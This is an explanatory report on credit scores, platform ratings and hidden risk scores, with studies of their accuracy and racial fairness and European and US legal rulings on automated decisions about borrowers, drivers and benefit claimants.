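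The lender still has to choose a threshold. If it earns $200 on a loan that someone repays and loses $8,000 on a default, it breaks even at odds of 40 to 1, which is about 594 points on this scale. It would refuse the applicant with 580 points, although 25 out of 26 people with that score would repay. Refusing can make business sense, because one default wipes out the profit on 40 good loans. But a default risk below 4 percent is very weak evidence that the person is unreliable, which matters when a landlord or an employer looks at the same file.

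### Errors in the file

The best count of errors in American credit reports dates from 2012, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, reported on 1,001 people who had checked their reports from all three bureaus with a trained helper. Twenty-six percent found at least one mistake that might affect their score, and the helpers encouraged them to dispute it. At least one bureau then changed the reports of 21 percent of all participants, and 13 percent saw their score change. About 5 percent moved into a better risk category, which could have meant cheaper loans.

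The 26 percent figure may include unfounded complaints, while the 5 percent figure leaves out genuine errors that a bureau refused to correct. The FTC followed up with people whose disputes had not been fully resolved and reported in 2015 that nearly 70 percent of them still believed something in their report was wrong. Even 5 percent of the people on file at each bureau would be more than 10 million people.

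Newer counts of credit report errors are less reliable. In 2021 the non-profit Consumer Reports had nearly 6,000 volunteers check their reports, and 34 percent found an error. People who already suspect a problem are more likely to volunteer, and many of the errors concerned names and addresses, which FICO's formula ignores.

### Why the score is less accurate for some borrowers

A credit score can also predict default poorly even when every entry in the file is correct. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) tested how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used rival of the FICO score, predicted default for different groups of mortgage applicants. They used TransUnion's records on 50 million anonymised people from 2009 to 2017.

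Nobody can see whether refused mortgage applicants would have repaid, so the two economists instead checked whether they fell 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years. Among people who did get mortgages, falling behind on these other debts was closely related to defaulting on the mortgage.

The economists measured accuracy by the "area under the curve" (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen borrower who repaid has a better score than a randomly chosen one who defaulted. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The AUC was 7 percent lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9 percent lower for the poorest quarter than for the rest. The economists had to infer minority status from names and addresses and use the bureau's estimates of income, but both agreed well with what borrowers had reported in public mortgage data.

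One possible cause is the formula. American law forbids lenders to use race in a scoring model, so the same weights must apply to everyone and may fit the majority best. Blattner and Nelson tested this by building their own models from the records of 364,979 applicants, with up to 219 facts about each. They tried training a separate model for each group, and giving the smaller groups more weight in a shared model. Neither change closed much of the gap, even with machine learning.

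The other possible cause is the data. Minority and low-income applicants more often had files with few loans, a short history, a past default or only one type of credit. These differences accounted for about half the gap. Most of the rest was among people with no default on file. Some of them may have used lenders that do not report to the bureaus. Some may also have had less stable finances, which would make default harder to predict from any file.

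A better algorithm can't help these borrowers much, because their files lack the information it would need. Being refused a loan also prolongs the problem, because the borrower misses a chance to add to the record the next lender will see.

To estimate how much this matters, Blattner and Nelson built a mathematical model of a mortgage lender. To learn how loans to borrowers on the edge of approval turned out, they used the fact that banks lend more freely just before regulators examine their service to local communities. In the model, making scores equally accurate for everyone cut the gap in approval rates by about half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants reversed refusals of people who were already worth lending to. The estimate is rough because it depends on simplifying assumptions, such as a lender that only accepts or refuses applicants and never adjusts its price.

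FICO tells consumers that independent research has shown its scores are not unfair to minorities. Whether that is true depends on the definition of fairness, and two reasonable definitions conflict. One, calibration, requires the average predicted risk in each group to match the share who default. The other requires people who behave the same way to get the same predicted risk on average, regardless of group.

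Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Incompatibility*, set out a short proof that a score can rarely satisfy both. Let b be a group's default rate, x the average predicted risk of its members who repay, and y that of its members who default. Calibration requires:

x(1 − b) + yb = b, which rearranges to x / (1 − y) = b / (1 − b)

The second definition requires x and y to be the same for both groups. The left side of the rearranged equation is then the same for both, so their default rates must be equal too. If 5 percent of one group and 10 percent of the other default, the right side is 0.053 for the first and 0.111 for the second, and no x and y fit both unless the forecast is perfect. In any realistic case, a calibrated score has to give some people in the second group higher predicted risks than people in the first who behave the same way.

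### Did scores make lending fairer?

The lending industry replies that the alternative to scoring was worse. FICO says scoring has expanded consumers' access to credit and lets lenders judge people quickly, consistently and objectively. In a 2007 report to Congress, the Federal Reserve mostly supported this view, concluding that scoring had probably made credit cheaper and easier to get, and that the facts used in the scoring models were not stand-ins for race.

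The same report found that Black borrowers defaulted somewhat more often than others with the same score, while recent immigrants defaulted less often. If anything, the scores slightly overstated the creditworthiness of Black borrowers as a group. This is compatible with what Blattner and Nelson found, because a noisy score can be about right for a group on average and still be too low for its most reliable members, whose files do not show how reliable they are.

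The reply is a strong argument for preferring scores to the old credit managers' sixth sense, which left a lot of room for prejudice, but a much weaker argument against improving the scores. If half the gap in approvals comes from noise, lenders could reduce the gap by collecting better evidence about people with thin credit files, without going back to personal judgment.

### American rights to see, dispute and know

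The Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles Americans to a free copy of their file from each bureau at least once a year. The copy does not include the FICO score. Anyone who finds a mistake can report it to the bureau or to the company that supplied the information, and both are responsible for correcting it. The bureau normally has 30 days to investigate.

A lender that refuses an application must also give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. When a score played a part, the reasons typically come from a list of "score factors" ranked by importance, which may include high card balances or too many recent applications.

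These rights work best against factual errors. An applicant can dispute a payment that the bureau wrongly recorded as missed, but has no similar way to challenge how heavily the formula weighs a payment they did miss. Someone with little credit history has nothing to dispute if their file is accurate.

### American discrimination law in 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, religion and several other traits. A lender that deliberately treats Black applicants worse breaks the law, and nobody proposes to change that. The current dispute is about disparate impact, the American legal term for when a policy treats everyone alike on paper but harms one group more. Credit scores mostly raise this second problem because their formulas leave race out.

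From 1977, Regulation B, which implements the ECOA, referred to an "effects test" for such policies. For example, if a lender's minimum score excluded far more Black applicants than white ones, the lender might have to show a legitimate business need for it. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of the regulation, removed the test and declared that the ECOA does not recognise disparate impact. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page, the change brings the regulation into line with the statute.

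The rule took effect on 21 July, but the agency had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The change carries out a 2025 executive order for all federal agencies to drop the concept. The National Consumer Law Center, a non-profit group, objects in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that Congress, courts and regulators had accepted disparate impact in lending for 50 years.

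It is unclear whether judges will accept the CFPB's reading, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and an association of community developers asked a federal court in Massachusetts to block the changes on 29 October 2026. It was the second lawsuit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

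In September, however, 14 state attorneys general announced that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections in lending and other areas (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey has its own disparate impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block. The association argues that lenders could comply only by taking race into account, which federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). For now, a lender whose scoring unintentionally excludes one group faces little risk of action by the CFPB, but may have to defend itself in some states.

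### What European lenders may look at

European law puts tighter limits on the data lenders can use. Under the EU's Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225), which has applied since 20 November 2026, a lender must assess a borrower using accurate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. That information must be necessary and proportionate to the loan. The directive bars lenders from using sensitive data, such as data on health or religion, and data from social networks.

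The exclusion responds to research on scoring people from their social networks, which Górski cites. Górski also warns that apparently neutral facts can act as proxies for race or gender. People scored on their contacts would also be held responsible for their friends' behaviour, which they cannot correct by paying their own bills.

When a lender uses automated processing, the directive entitles the borrower to a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and how it affected the decision. The borrower can also ask for a person to review it. The EU's AI Act generally treats credit scoring as a high-risk use, not as banned social scoring, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

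### SCHUFA and the question of who decides

In 2018, the German woman from whom SCHUFA had withheld the details of her score asked the data protection authority of the state of Hesse to order the bureau to explain the score and delete the entries she believed were wrong. The authority refused in 2020. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the central question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

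The question depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects on them. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions, because it only sent information to lenders, who then decided.

The Wiesbaden court warned that borrowers would have a right to an explanation but no way to get one, as the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) records. SCHUFA would not have to explain its method if it was treated as having made no decision, and the lender could not explain the method because it did not know it.

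On 7 December 2023 the CJEU ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, points out that this ruling depended on the factual finding that an insufficient SCHUFA score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". A bureau whose clients give the score less weight might therefore fall outside the rule, and the CJEU did not say exactly how much weight counts as drawing "strongly" on it.

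The CJEU also read Article 22 as a general prohibition, so it applies even if nobody objects, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes. The article exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A German statute might have provided the legal authorisation. It forbids scores based only on a person's address, for instance, and requires a scientifically recognised statistical method. But the Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about it, because the statute regulates how companies use a score, not how a bureau creates one. The CJEU left that question to the German judges.

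SCHUFA has changed some of its practices. In spring 2023, while a related case was pending, it cut the time it keeps records of a completed personal bankruptcy from three years to six months. The CJEU confirmed in that case, on the same day as its scoring judgment, that a bureau may not keep such records longer than the public register does. In 2025 SCHUFA presented a new score with 12 published criteria and a scale from 100 to 999 points, designed so that consumers can calculate their own score. This largely answers the complaint about secrecy, but it does not settle whether a lender may refuse someone on the score alone.

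### A phone contract for €10 a month

The next case concerned what counts as a proper explanation. An Austrian woman, known in court papers as CK, wanted a mobile phone contract for €10 a month. The operator refused her because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). She wanted to know why the check had gone against her.

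On 27 February 2025 the CJEU ruled that CK was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, but it does not have to publish its algorithm, according to cdbf.ch's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*. CK must be able to see which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation is enough, according to datenrecht.ch, a Swiss site on data law. The CJEU suggested that a company might instead tell people how much the result would have changed with different data.

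After this ruling, a credit bureau can no longer decide for itself to withhold its factors and their weights, as SCHUFA did. A company that wants to protect a trade secret has to show the information to the regulator or the court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's.

Górski argues that even a good technical explanation may not be enough. A bank might tell a 55-year-old that age contributed 40 percent to the refusal, or that the application would have succeeded at 50. The applicant still doesn't know whether the bank was entitled to count age at all. Górski wants lenders to give a legal justification as well as a description of the model. The CJEU's judgment does not clearly require this, but a person needs something like it to challenge a decision in which every fact is correct.

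### Experian in the Netherlands

In 2025 the Dutch data protection authority fined Experian's Dutch subsidiary €2.7 million. Experian had been selling credit reports and scores to telecom providers, online shops and landlords. People with low scores could be refused or asked for a larger deposit. According to the law firm DLA Piper, Experian built a very large database from public registers and from telecom and energy companies that sold information about their customers.

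The case began with complaints from people who had faced such refusals and deposits without knowing that Experian had scored them, so they could not correct their records. The authority found that Experian had not properly informed people about the data it collected, had not shown why some of that data was necessary rather than just useful, and had kept records for too long under outdated industry guidelines.

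The second finding matters most for scoring in general, because almost any extra fact about a person might improve a forecast a little. Under the authority's reasoning, that small gain in accuracy does not by itself justify collecting the fact. Experian accepted the fine. It had already stopped scoring Dutch consumers in January 2025, and it promised to delete the database by the end of that year.

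### From loans to jobs, homes and insurance

Dutch landlords were using Experian's scores to choose tenants, and American landlords, insurers and employers also use credit records. Some of these uses are less like lending than others. A landlord wants to know whether a tenant will pay each month, which is close to what a lender wants to know, but a car insurer wants to know who will make a claim. The FTC reported in 2007 that scores built from credit records predict claims, but it could not establish why.

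Credit checks are hardest to defend in hiring. Employers want to know whether an applicant will do the job well, but late payments may only show that the applicant has been ill or out of work. Losing the job offer then makes the debts harder to pay. Several American states have restricted credit checks by employers for reasons like these.

*Deleting a Signal*, by the economists Alexander Bartik and Scott Nelson, found that the bans reduced the rate at which Black job-seekers found work by about 3 percentage points, contrary to what supporters had hoped. Black workers hired after a ban were also about 4 percentage points more likely to lose the job involuntarily.

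Bartik and Nelson attribute this to employers falling back on interviews and other ways of judging applicants, which were much less accurate for Black applicants than for white ones. Credit records were a poor guide to who would be a good worker, but for Black applicants they were better than the alternatives. The averages also combine opposite effects on individuals. A Black applicant with a clean credit record lost a way to prove reliability to a sceptical employer, while one with unpaid medical bills no longer had to explain them.

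## How do online platforms score their users and workers?

Most online platforms don't see people's credit files, so they build their own records. Some of these are visible to users. For example, passengers rate an Uber driver, and the next passenger sees the average. Others are hidden estimates of whether an account is fraudulent or a guest is likely to throw a party. People usually discover these only when a booking fails or an account stops working.

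### Why almost everyone has close to five stars

eBay, Uber and the home-rental site Airbnb all ask people to rate each other after a deal, but they handle the answers differently. eBay shows what percentage of a seller's recent ratings were positive. Since 2008 it has not let sellers give buyers negative feedback, because some used it to retaliate. Uber drivers and passengers give each other one to five stars, and the app shows the average of the last 500 ratings. Airbnb guests rate the whole stay and give separate marks for things like cleanliness. Hosts review guests too, and Airbnb publishes neither review until both are in or 14 days have passed.

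Hardly anyone gets a low rating. The median eBay seller has 100 percent positive feedback, and a seller at the 10th percentile still has 98.21 percent, according to *Reputation dependent pricing strategy* (2021). Nearly 90 percent of Uber trips in Chicago in early 2017 got five stars.

Scores have also risen over time. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) found that buyers' ratings of sellers became substantially more positive in five online marketplaces. *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024) notes that the average rating on the freelancing site oDesk rose by one star in seven years. An earlier version of the 2022 study, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), attributed at least 35 to 45 percent of the rise in one marketplace to people applying lower standards. Better service could also explain part of the increase.

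They explain it as a loop. Most people don't want to damage someone's livelihood over a mediocre job, so they round up. That raises the average, which makes a once-ordinary score look bad and gives the next customer even more reason to round up. The marketplace they studied happened to provide a test. Customers were candid when it introduced a new kind of private feedback, but when the site suddenly made this feedback public, scores began to climb.

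Fear of retaliation also pushes ratings up. In *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-Sided Reputation Systems*, Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021) studied a large experiment in which Airbnb hid reviews from some hosts and guests until both had written one. These users retaliated less and gave lower ratings, but the researchers found no sign that this drove poor listings off the site. Changing the wording of the rating scale may reduce inflation more. *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* describes a randomised trial on a labour platform in which inflation fell significantly when the top answers were phrases such as "the best I have ever hired", which people are reluctant to use for everyone.

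Inflated ratings can still be informative. If nearly every seller has 99 or 100 percent positive ratings, one with 95 percent stands out. In *Learning from Online Ratings* (2023), Hui, Klein and Stahl fitted a model of rating behaviour to eBay data and calculated that after 25 transactions the ratings would identify a seller's type correctly more than 95 percent of the time. This result depends on the model being right about how people rate, and it is little help to someone who has made only a few sales.

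### Three bad ratings in twenty

A fixed cut-off makes small differences near the top matter a great deal. Business Insider reported in 2015 that Uber could deactivate American drivers whose average fell below 4.6. If a driver has n ratings, of which k are one star and the rest are five, the average is:

average = 5 − 4k/n

A new driver with three one-star ratings out of 20 has an average of 4.4, even if the other 17 passengers gave five stars. The driver would need ten more five-star trips to reach 4.6. A driver who got four stars from every passenger would be far below the cutoff, although many of those passengers probably meant four stars as a good mark.

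Luck also affects a driver's average. Suppose all drivers are equally good, but one passenger in 20 gives one star because of traffic or a bad mood, and the rest give five. Drivers would average 4.8 in the long run. But the chance of getting at least three one-star ratings in the first 20 is about 7.5 percent, so roughly one new driver in 13 would fall below 4.6 through no fault of their own. Over 500 trips, a driver would need 51 one-star ratings to fall below 4.6, about twice the expected 25, which almost never happens. A platform can avoid most of this error by waiting for more ratings before it acts.

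Collecting more ratings doesn't remove the effect of prejudice. If three in ten passengers take off one star because of a driver's race, the driver's average drops by 0.3, say from 4.8 to 4.5, however many trips the driver makes.

### What a good name is worth

In *The Value of Reputation on eBay* (2006), Resnick, Zeckhauser and two colleagues directly measured how a seller's reputation affects what buyers will pay. An established dealer in vintage postcards sold matched batches of cards under his usual name and under new identities that he also ran. He described, packed and posted both batches himself, so feedback was almost the only difference buyers could see. They were willing to pay 8.1 percent more to the established name.

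In a smaller experiment, the researchers compared new sellers with one or two negative ratings to new sellers with none. The bad ratings made no difference to what buyers would pay, perhaps because buyers were already wary of anyone new. The 8.1 percent comes from one dealer selling inexpensive goods, so it may not hold elsewhere. Still, it gives a rough idea of what honest newcomers lose while they build a record, and of what an established seller would lose by starting again on another site.

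### Ratings and race

Airbnb lets many hosts decide whom to accept, and a guest's name may suggest their race. Edelman, Luca and Svirsky (2017), in *Racial Discrimination in the Sharing Economy*, sent booking requests to about 6,400 hosts in five American cities from invented guest accounts. The accounts differed only in the guest's name, which was common among either white or Black Americans. Hosts accepted about 50 percent of requests from guests with white-sounding names and 42 percent from guests with Black-sounding names. The gap appeared among both people sharing their own homes and landlords with several properties. It was largest among hosts who had never had a Black guest.

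Those invented guests had no reviews. Cui, Li and Zhang (2020), in *Reducing Discrimination with Reviews in the Sharing Economy*, ran four similar experiments with 1,801 hosts to test whether reviews reduce discrimination. When guests had no reviews, hosts were 19.2 percentage points less likely to accept those with Black-sounding names than those with white-sounding names. When each guest had one positive review, the two groups' acceptance rates were statistically indistinguishable. A lukewarm or blank review also narrowed the gap, but guests' descriptions of themselves as tidy and friendly did not.

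The most likely explanation is that many hosts were using race to guess how a stranger would behave, and stopped once they had evidence from another host. A study of this size could miss a small remaining gap, so it doesn't prove that a review removes all discrimination. But the effect is large, and it is one of the best arguments for keeping a record of people's conduct. Without such a record, some people will judge by appearance instead, much as employers did after American states banned credit checks in hiring.

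Guests can have trouble getting their first review. Airbnb reported in 2022 that guests perceived as Black or Latino had fewer reviews than white guests, and that guests with reviews were more successful at booking. Guests whom hosts reject more often have fewer chances to earn the reviews that would help them book. Airbnb responded by making it easier for people traveling in a group to get their own reviews.

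Ratings can also reflect prejudice. *Scale dichotomization reduces customer racial discrimination and income inequality* (Botelho, Jun and colleagues, Nature, 2025) examines a home-repair platform that replaced its five-star scale with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Under the five-star scale, customers rated non-white workers slightly lower than white workers, and non-white workers earned about 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned. Both gaps disappeared after the change.

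The researchers think the five-star scale let people make small deductions. A mildly prejudiced customer who would never call good work bad might still give it four stars instead of five. With only two choices, customers had to decide whether the job was done properly, and most gave a thumbs up. The platform switched everyone at once, so something else might have changed at the same time, but the researchers found a similar pattern in online experiments where they controlled the scale. A thumbs up doesn't distinguish adequate work from excellent work, but this loses little information on a platform where nearly everyone already gets five stars.

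### Scores that users cannot see

Star ratings come from people who met the person they rate, while hidden scores mostly come from software that tracks what an account does. Sift, an American company, sells fraud scores to online businesses. A client sends it data on actions such as logging in, adding a card or placing an order, along with details of the device. Sift returns a score from 0 (lowest risk) to 100 (highest risk), with separate scores for different problems, such as stolen cards and hijacked accounts. The client decides which scores lead it to approve, manually check or block an order.

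The journalist Kashmir Hill asked Sift for her file and described it in the New York Times article *I Got Access to My Secret Consumer Score* (2019). The file ran to more than 400 pages and included every message she had sent to Airbnb hosts, years of takeaway orders placed through Yelp, and a log of when she had opened a cryptocurrency app. It did not show how much any of this affected her scores. Users of China's Sesame Credit can look up their score, but someone whose order fails because of Sift may never hear of the company.

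Sift's customers have a good reason to share data, because a thief who has just used a stolen card at one shop will probably try it at another, and the second shop would not otherwise know about the first use. Sharing the data is still a mild form of context transfer, since a person's behaviour on a dating site could affect a purchase on a different site. The European court's reasoning about the German credit bureau SCHUFA might apply to a business that automatically follows such a score. However, a single declined order may not affect anyone seriously enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply.

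Facebook's best-known hidden score had a narrow use. In August 2018, Elizabeth Dwoskin reported in The Washington Post that the company was rating users' trustworthiness on a scale from zero to one. Facebook had asked people to report false news, but some of them reported true stories they disliked. Tessa Lyons, the manager in charge, said the company gave more weight to reports from people whose earlier reports fact-checkers had confirmed. Facebook denied having a single reputation score for its users and called the headline misleading.

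Both accounts can be true, because Facebook did estimate how reliable people were at reporting false news, and nobody has shown that it used the number for anything else. A low score made a person's next report count for less, a light consequence closely tied to the conduct being scored. Facebook did not publish the formula or let people see their scores, so outsiders cannot check the details.

People most often confuse documented practice with speculation when they discuss Airbnb. In 2017 it bought Trooly, a start-up with a patent on judging trustworthiness from what people post online. The patent lists traits such as narcissism and psychopathy, and behaviour such as involvement in pornography or writing posts with negative language. In 2020 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission that Airbnb was secretly scoring its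 guests in this way. Airbnb replied that owning a patent does not mean using everything in it. There is no public evidence that Airbnb has ever scored a guest for psychopathy.

Airbnb openly says that it scores every reservation for risk. Its system for preventing parties uses the age of the guest's account, whether they have good reviews, how far they live from the property, and whether the booking is for a weekend. Someone with a new account who tries to book a whole house nearby for one Saturday night may find it unavailable. These facts are much more relevant to the risk of a party than a personality test would be. But they don't show what a particular guest intends, and a local family who need somewhere to stay while their kitchen is repaired could fit the same pattern.

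Platforms also score how workers behave. The food delivery company Deliveroo gave Italian riders with good attendance records earlier access to shifts. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that this unlawfully penalised riders who missed work because they were ill or on strike (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). Even accurate attendance records could lead to unfair results, because they left out why a rider had been absent.

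### Losing an Uber account

A driver whose account is closed loses income at once, whereas a shopper whose order fails can go to another shop. Simet and Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch report that nearly a third of the platform workers their organisation surveyed in Texas said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and that nearly half of those were later cleared. The first figure could be too high, because people who have lost an account may be more likely to answer such a survey. The second is more worrying because it suggests that many of the deactivations were mistakes. In research across a dozen countries, drivers also told the organisation that they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing might lower their ratings.

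On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases about drivers for Uber and its rival Ola. Most of the drivers worked in Britain, but Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. In the best-known case, Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for fraud and told them the decision was final. Uber gave three of them no details of the alleged fraud.

Uber argued that people had made these decisions. Its software used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud, and two members of its risk team then had to examine the case, according to *Uber judgment*, a note on the ruling by the law firm BDK Advokati. But Uber could not explain how the employees had influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had asked the three drivers for their side. The review was little more than a "purely symbolic act", in words quoted by Fountain Court Chambers, a set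 of London barristers, and the court treated the closures as automated decisions that broke Article 22.

The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which convinced the court that a person had really been involved. The ruling therefore lets platforms use fraud scores and dismiss people over them, as long as someone with the power to change the result considers the case. An employee who simply confirms what the software found does not meet that standard.

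The other two cases were about access to information. The drivers wanted to know how Uber matched them with passengers, set prices and worked out their average ratings, and how Ola calculated a "fraud probability score" for each driver. Lomas (2023) reported in *Drivers in Europe net big data rights win against Uber and Ola* that the court considered several of these practices automated decision-making, including rating drivers and calculating the fraud scores. The companies had to disclose the factors behind such decisions and roughly how much each one counted, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. Uber and Ola said this would reveal trade secrets and help cheats, but the court replied that they could protect their secrets by giving partial information rather than refusing altogether.

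In October 2023 a court found that Uber had still not given two dismissed drivers the explanation they had won in court. It ordered Uber to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day it failed to comply, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, the legal scholar Metikoš (2023) calls the rulings only a partial victory because the court limited the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. If a manager makes the final choice but relies heavily on a score, the driver may have no right to know how the score works. Austria's data protection authority had taken a broader view in 2020, ordering an explanation for a decision that was not fully automated.

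The largest penalty so far came from a separate complaint by 171 French drivers. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically suspending drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and for telling them too little about it. Drivers whose ratings stayed low lost their accounts permanently, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The cases date from 2018 to 2022, and the board says Uber has since stopped the violations.

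Uber has appealed. It says it never automated permanent deactivations and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021, as Sterling reported for Reuters in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. That figure excludes temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, which the software could trigger when it flagged a driver for taking a needless detour or accepting a trip without meaning to complete it. Uber says these suspensions were usually brief. The small number of deactivations supports Uber's complaint that the fine is disproportionate, but it has little bearing on whether the process was lawful for the drivers who went through it.

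In a class action on behalf of drivers, a foundation argues that Uber also breaks Article 22 when its software sets each driver's pay and decides who is offered a ride, according to a document from de Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary. If the court agrees, the ban would cover these everyday decisions as well as dismissals.

### The Platform Work Directive

Under the EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024, only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss a platform worker, and platforms must tell workers how automated systems judge their performance. The directive also bans platforms from processing data on workers' emotional or psychological state. Workers can ask for an explanation and a human review of important decisions, including those that an automated system supported but did not make. This closes much of the gap that Metikoš found in the Amsterdam rulings.

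These rules on algorithms protect self-employed workers as well as employees. The directive also gives workers the right to take their data, including their ratings and reviews, to another platform. If a rival platform accepts the ratings, a driver with years of good service would not have to start without a rating. But the platform may not want to accept them, since it cannot easily tell whether 4.8 stars on another app means the same as 4.8 on its own.

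About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to Haász's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, while Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented parts of it. A driver in one of the late countries generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company yet and must still rely on the GDPR.

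### Reasons and complaints under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, gives ordinary users some similar protection. A platform that suspends an account, removes a post or makes it harder to find because the content is illegal or breaks the platform's terms must give the user a clear statement of the facts, the rule the user broke, whether the platform used automated means, and how to challenge the decision. Users have at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform may not use software alone to decide complaints. Users can also go to an independent dispute body, although its decision does not bind the platform. Small companies are exempt from the complaint rules.

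The DSA also requires platforms to keep a kind of record on their users. They must warn and then suspend people who frequently post clearly illegal content, and must stop processing reports from people who frequently submit clearly unfounded ones. The second duty resembles what Facebook was doing in 2018, but the DSA adds conditions that Facebook's score lacked. Platforms must explain their policy in their terms, judge each case individually, and consider the number of bad posts or reports, their share of the person's total, their seriousness and, where possible, the person's intent.

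The duty to give reasons covers only restrictions based on content that the user provided, so it probably does not help an Airbnb guest whose booking fails because a risk score predicted a party. It probably does not help Uber drivers either, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that Uber provides a transport service, not merely an online one.

It can, however, reveal a restriction that a platform has not disclosed. In 2023 the social network X made the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, harder for other users to find. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that X had not given him proper reasons for the restriction, as the DSA requires. In a related case, the court treated the restriction as an automated decision under the GDPR.

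## What happened when democratic governments scored benefit claimants?

Unlike a platform's users, a family on benefits cannot switch to another provider. Since the early 2010s, authorities in several European democracies have used software to sort claimants. Dutch and French agencies used it to choose whom to investigate, and Polish job centres used it to decide who got help finding work. The Dutch cases are the best documented because judges, members of parliament and journalists have examined them.

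### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch parents who work or study can claim part of the cost of childcare from the tax authority. It pays in advance, based on the parents' own estimates of their income and childcare hours, and corrects the amount later, so honest mistakes are common. The authority scored applications with a program that estimated how likely each one was to be inaccurate, which Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls a risk classification model. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, but they could not see why a score was high.

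*Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (DutchNews, 2021) reports that the model used citizenship, among other factors, and gave applicants a higher score if they were not Dutch citizens. An article in the AI Incident Database instead names dual nationality and low income as risk indicators. Dual nationality is a different criterion, since a Dutch citizen with a second passport is still a Dutch citizen. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority had broken the law by using citizenship in the model and by keeping records of a second nationality for about 1.4 million Dutch citizens when it should have deleted them. Foreigners living lawfully in the Netherlands can also claim the benefit, so lacking Dutch citizenship did not make a claim invalid.

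The tax authority also ran a fraud register, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), which was separate from the model and covered taxpayers of all kinds. It listed more than 270,000 people when the authority shut it down in February 2020. Officials added people on mere suspicion and often left them there after an investigation found nothing. The tax authority did not tell people they were on the register. Some could not get a payment plan for a debt and never learned why. In 2022 the data protection authority fined the tax authority €3.7 million over the register.

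When officials were suspicious of a childcare claim, they might stop the payments before asking for contracts, invoices and bank statements going back years. Parents who could not produce every document, or whose documents officials considered incomplete, had to repay the benefit. If officials decided that a parent had acted with intent or gross negligence, the parent also lost the right to an affordable payment plan.

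Many families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros. Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) describes Chermaine Leysner, who received a letter in 2012 demanding that she repay her childcare allowance going back to 2008. Other parents lost jobs and homes. Child protection services took more than a thousand children from affected families into care. However, when Statistics Netherlands compared these families with similar ones in 2022, it found no sign that the affair had made such measures more likely.

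### The score and the repayment rules

Leysner's letter arrived a year before the tax authority launched its model in 2013, so the model cannot have flagged her. Officials found many other families without the model, for example by investigating a childminding agency and stopping payments to all the parents who used it. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom that has investigated welfare algorithms in five European countries, writes that the extent of the model's role in the affair "remains unclear".

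The size of the debts had a different cause, an all-or-nothing reading of the benefits law. Suppose a family's childcare costs €10,000 a year, the benefit covers €9,000, and the parents can prove they paid €9,800. A proportional rule would cut the benefit by 2 percent, so they would owe €180, but under the all-or-nothing rule they owed the full €9,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld this reading for years and abandoned it only in October 2019.

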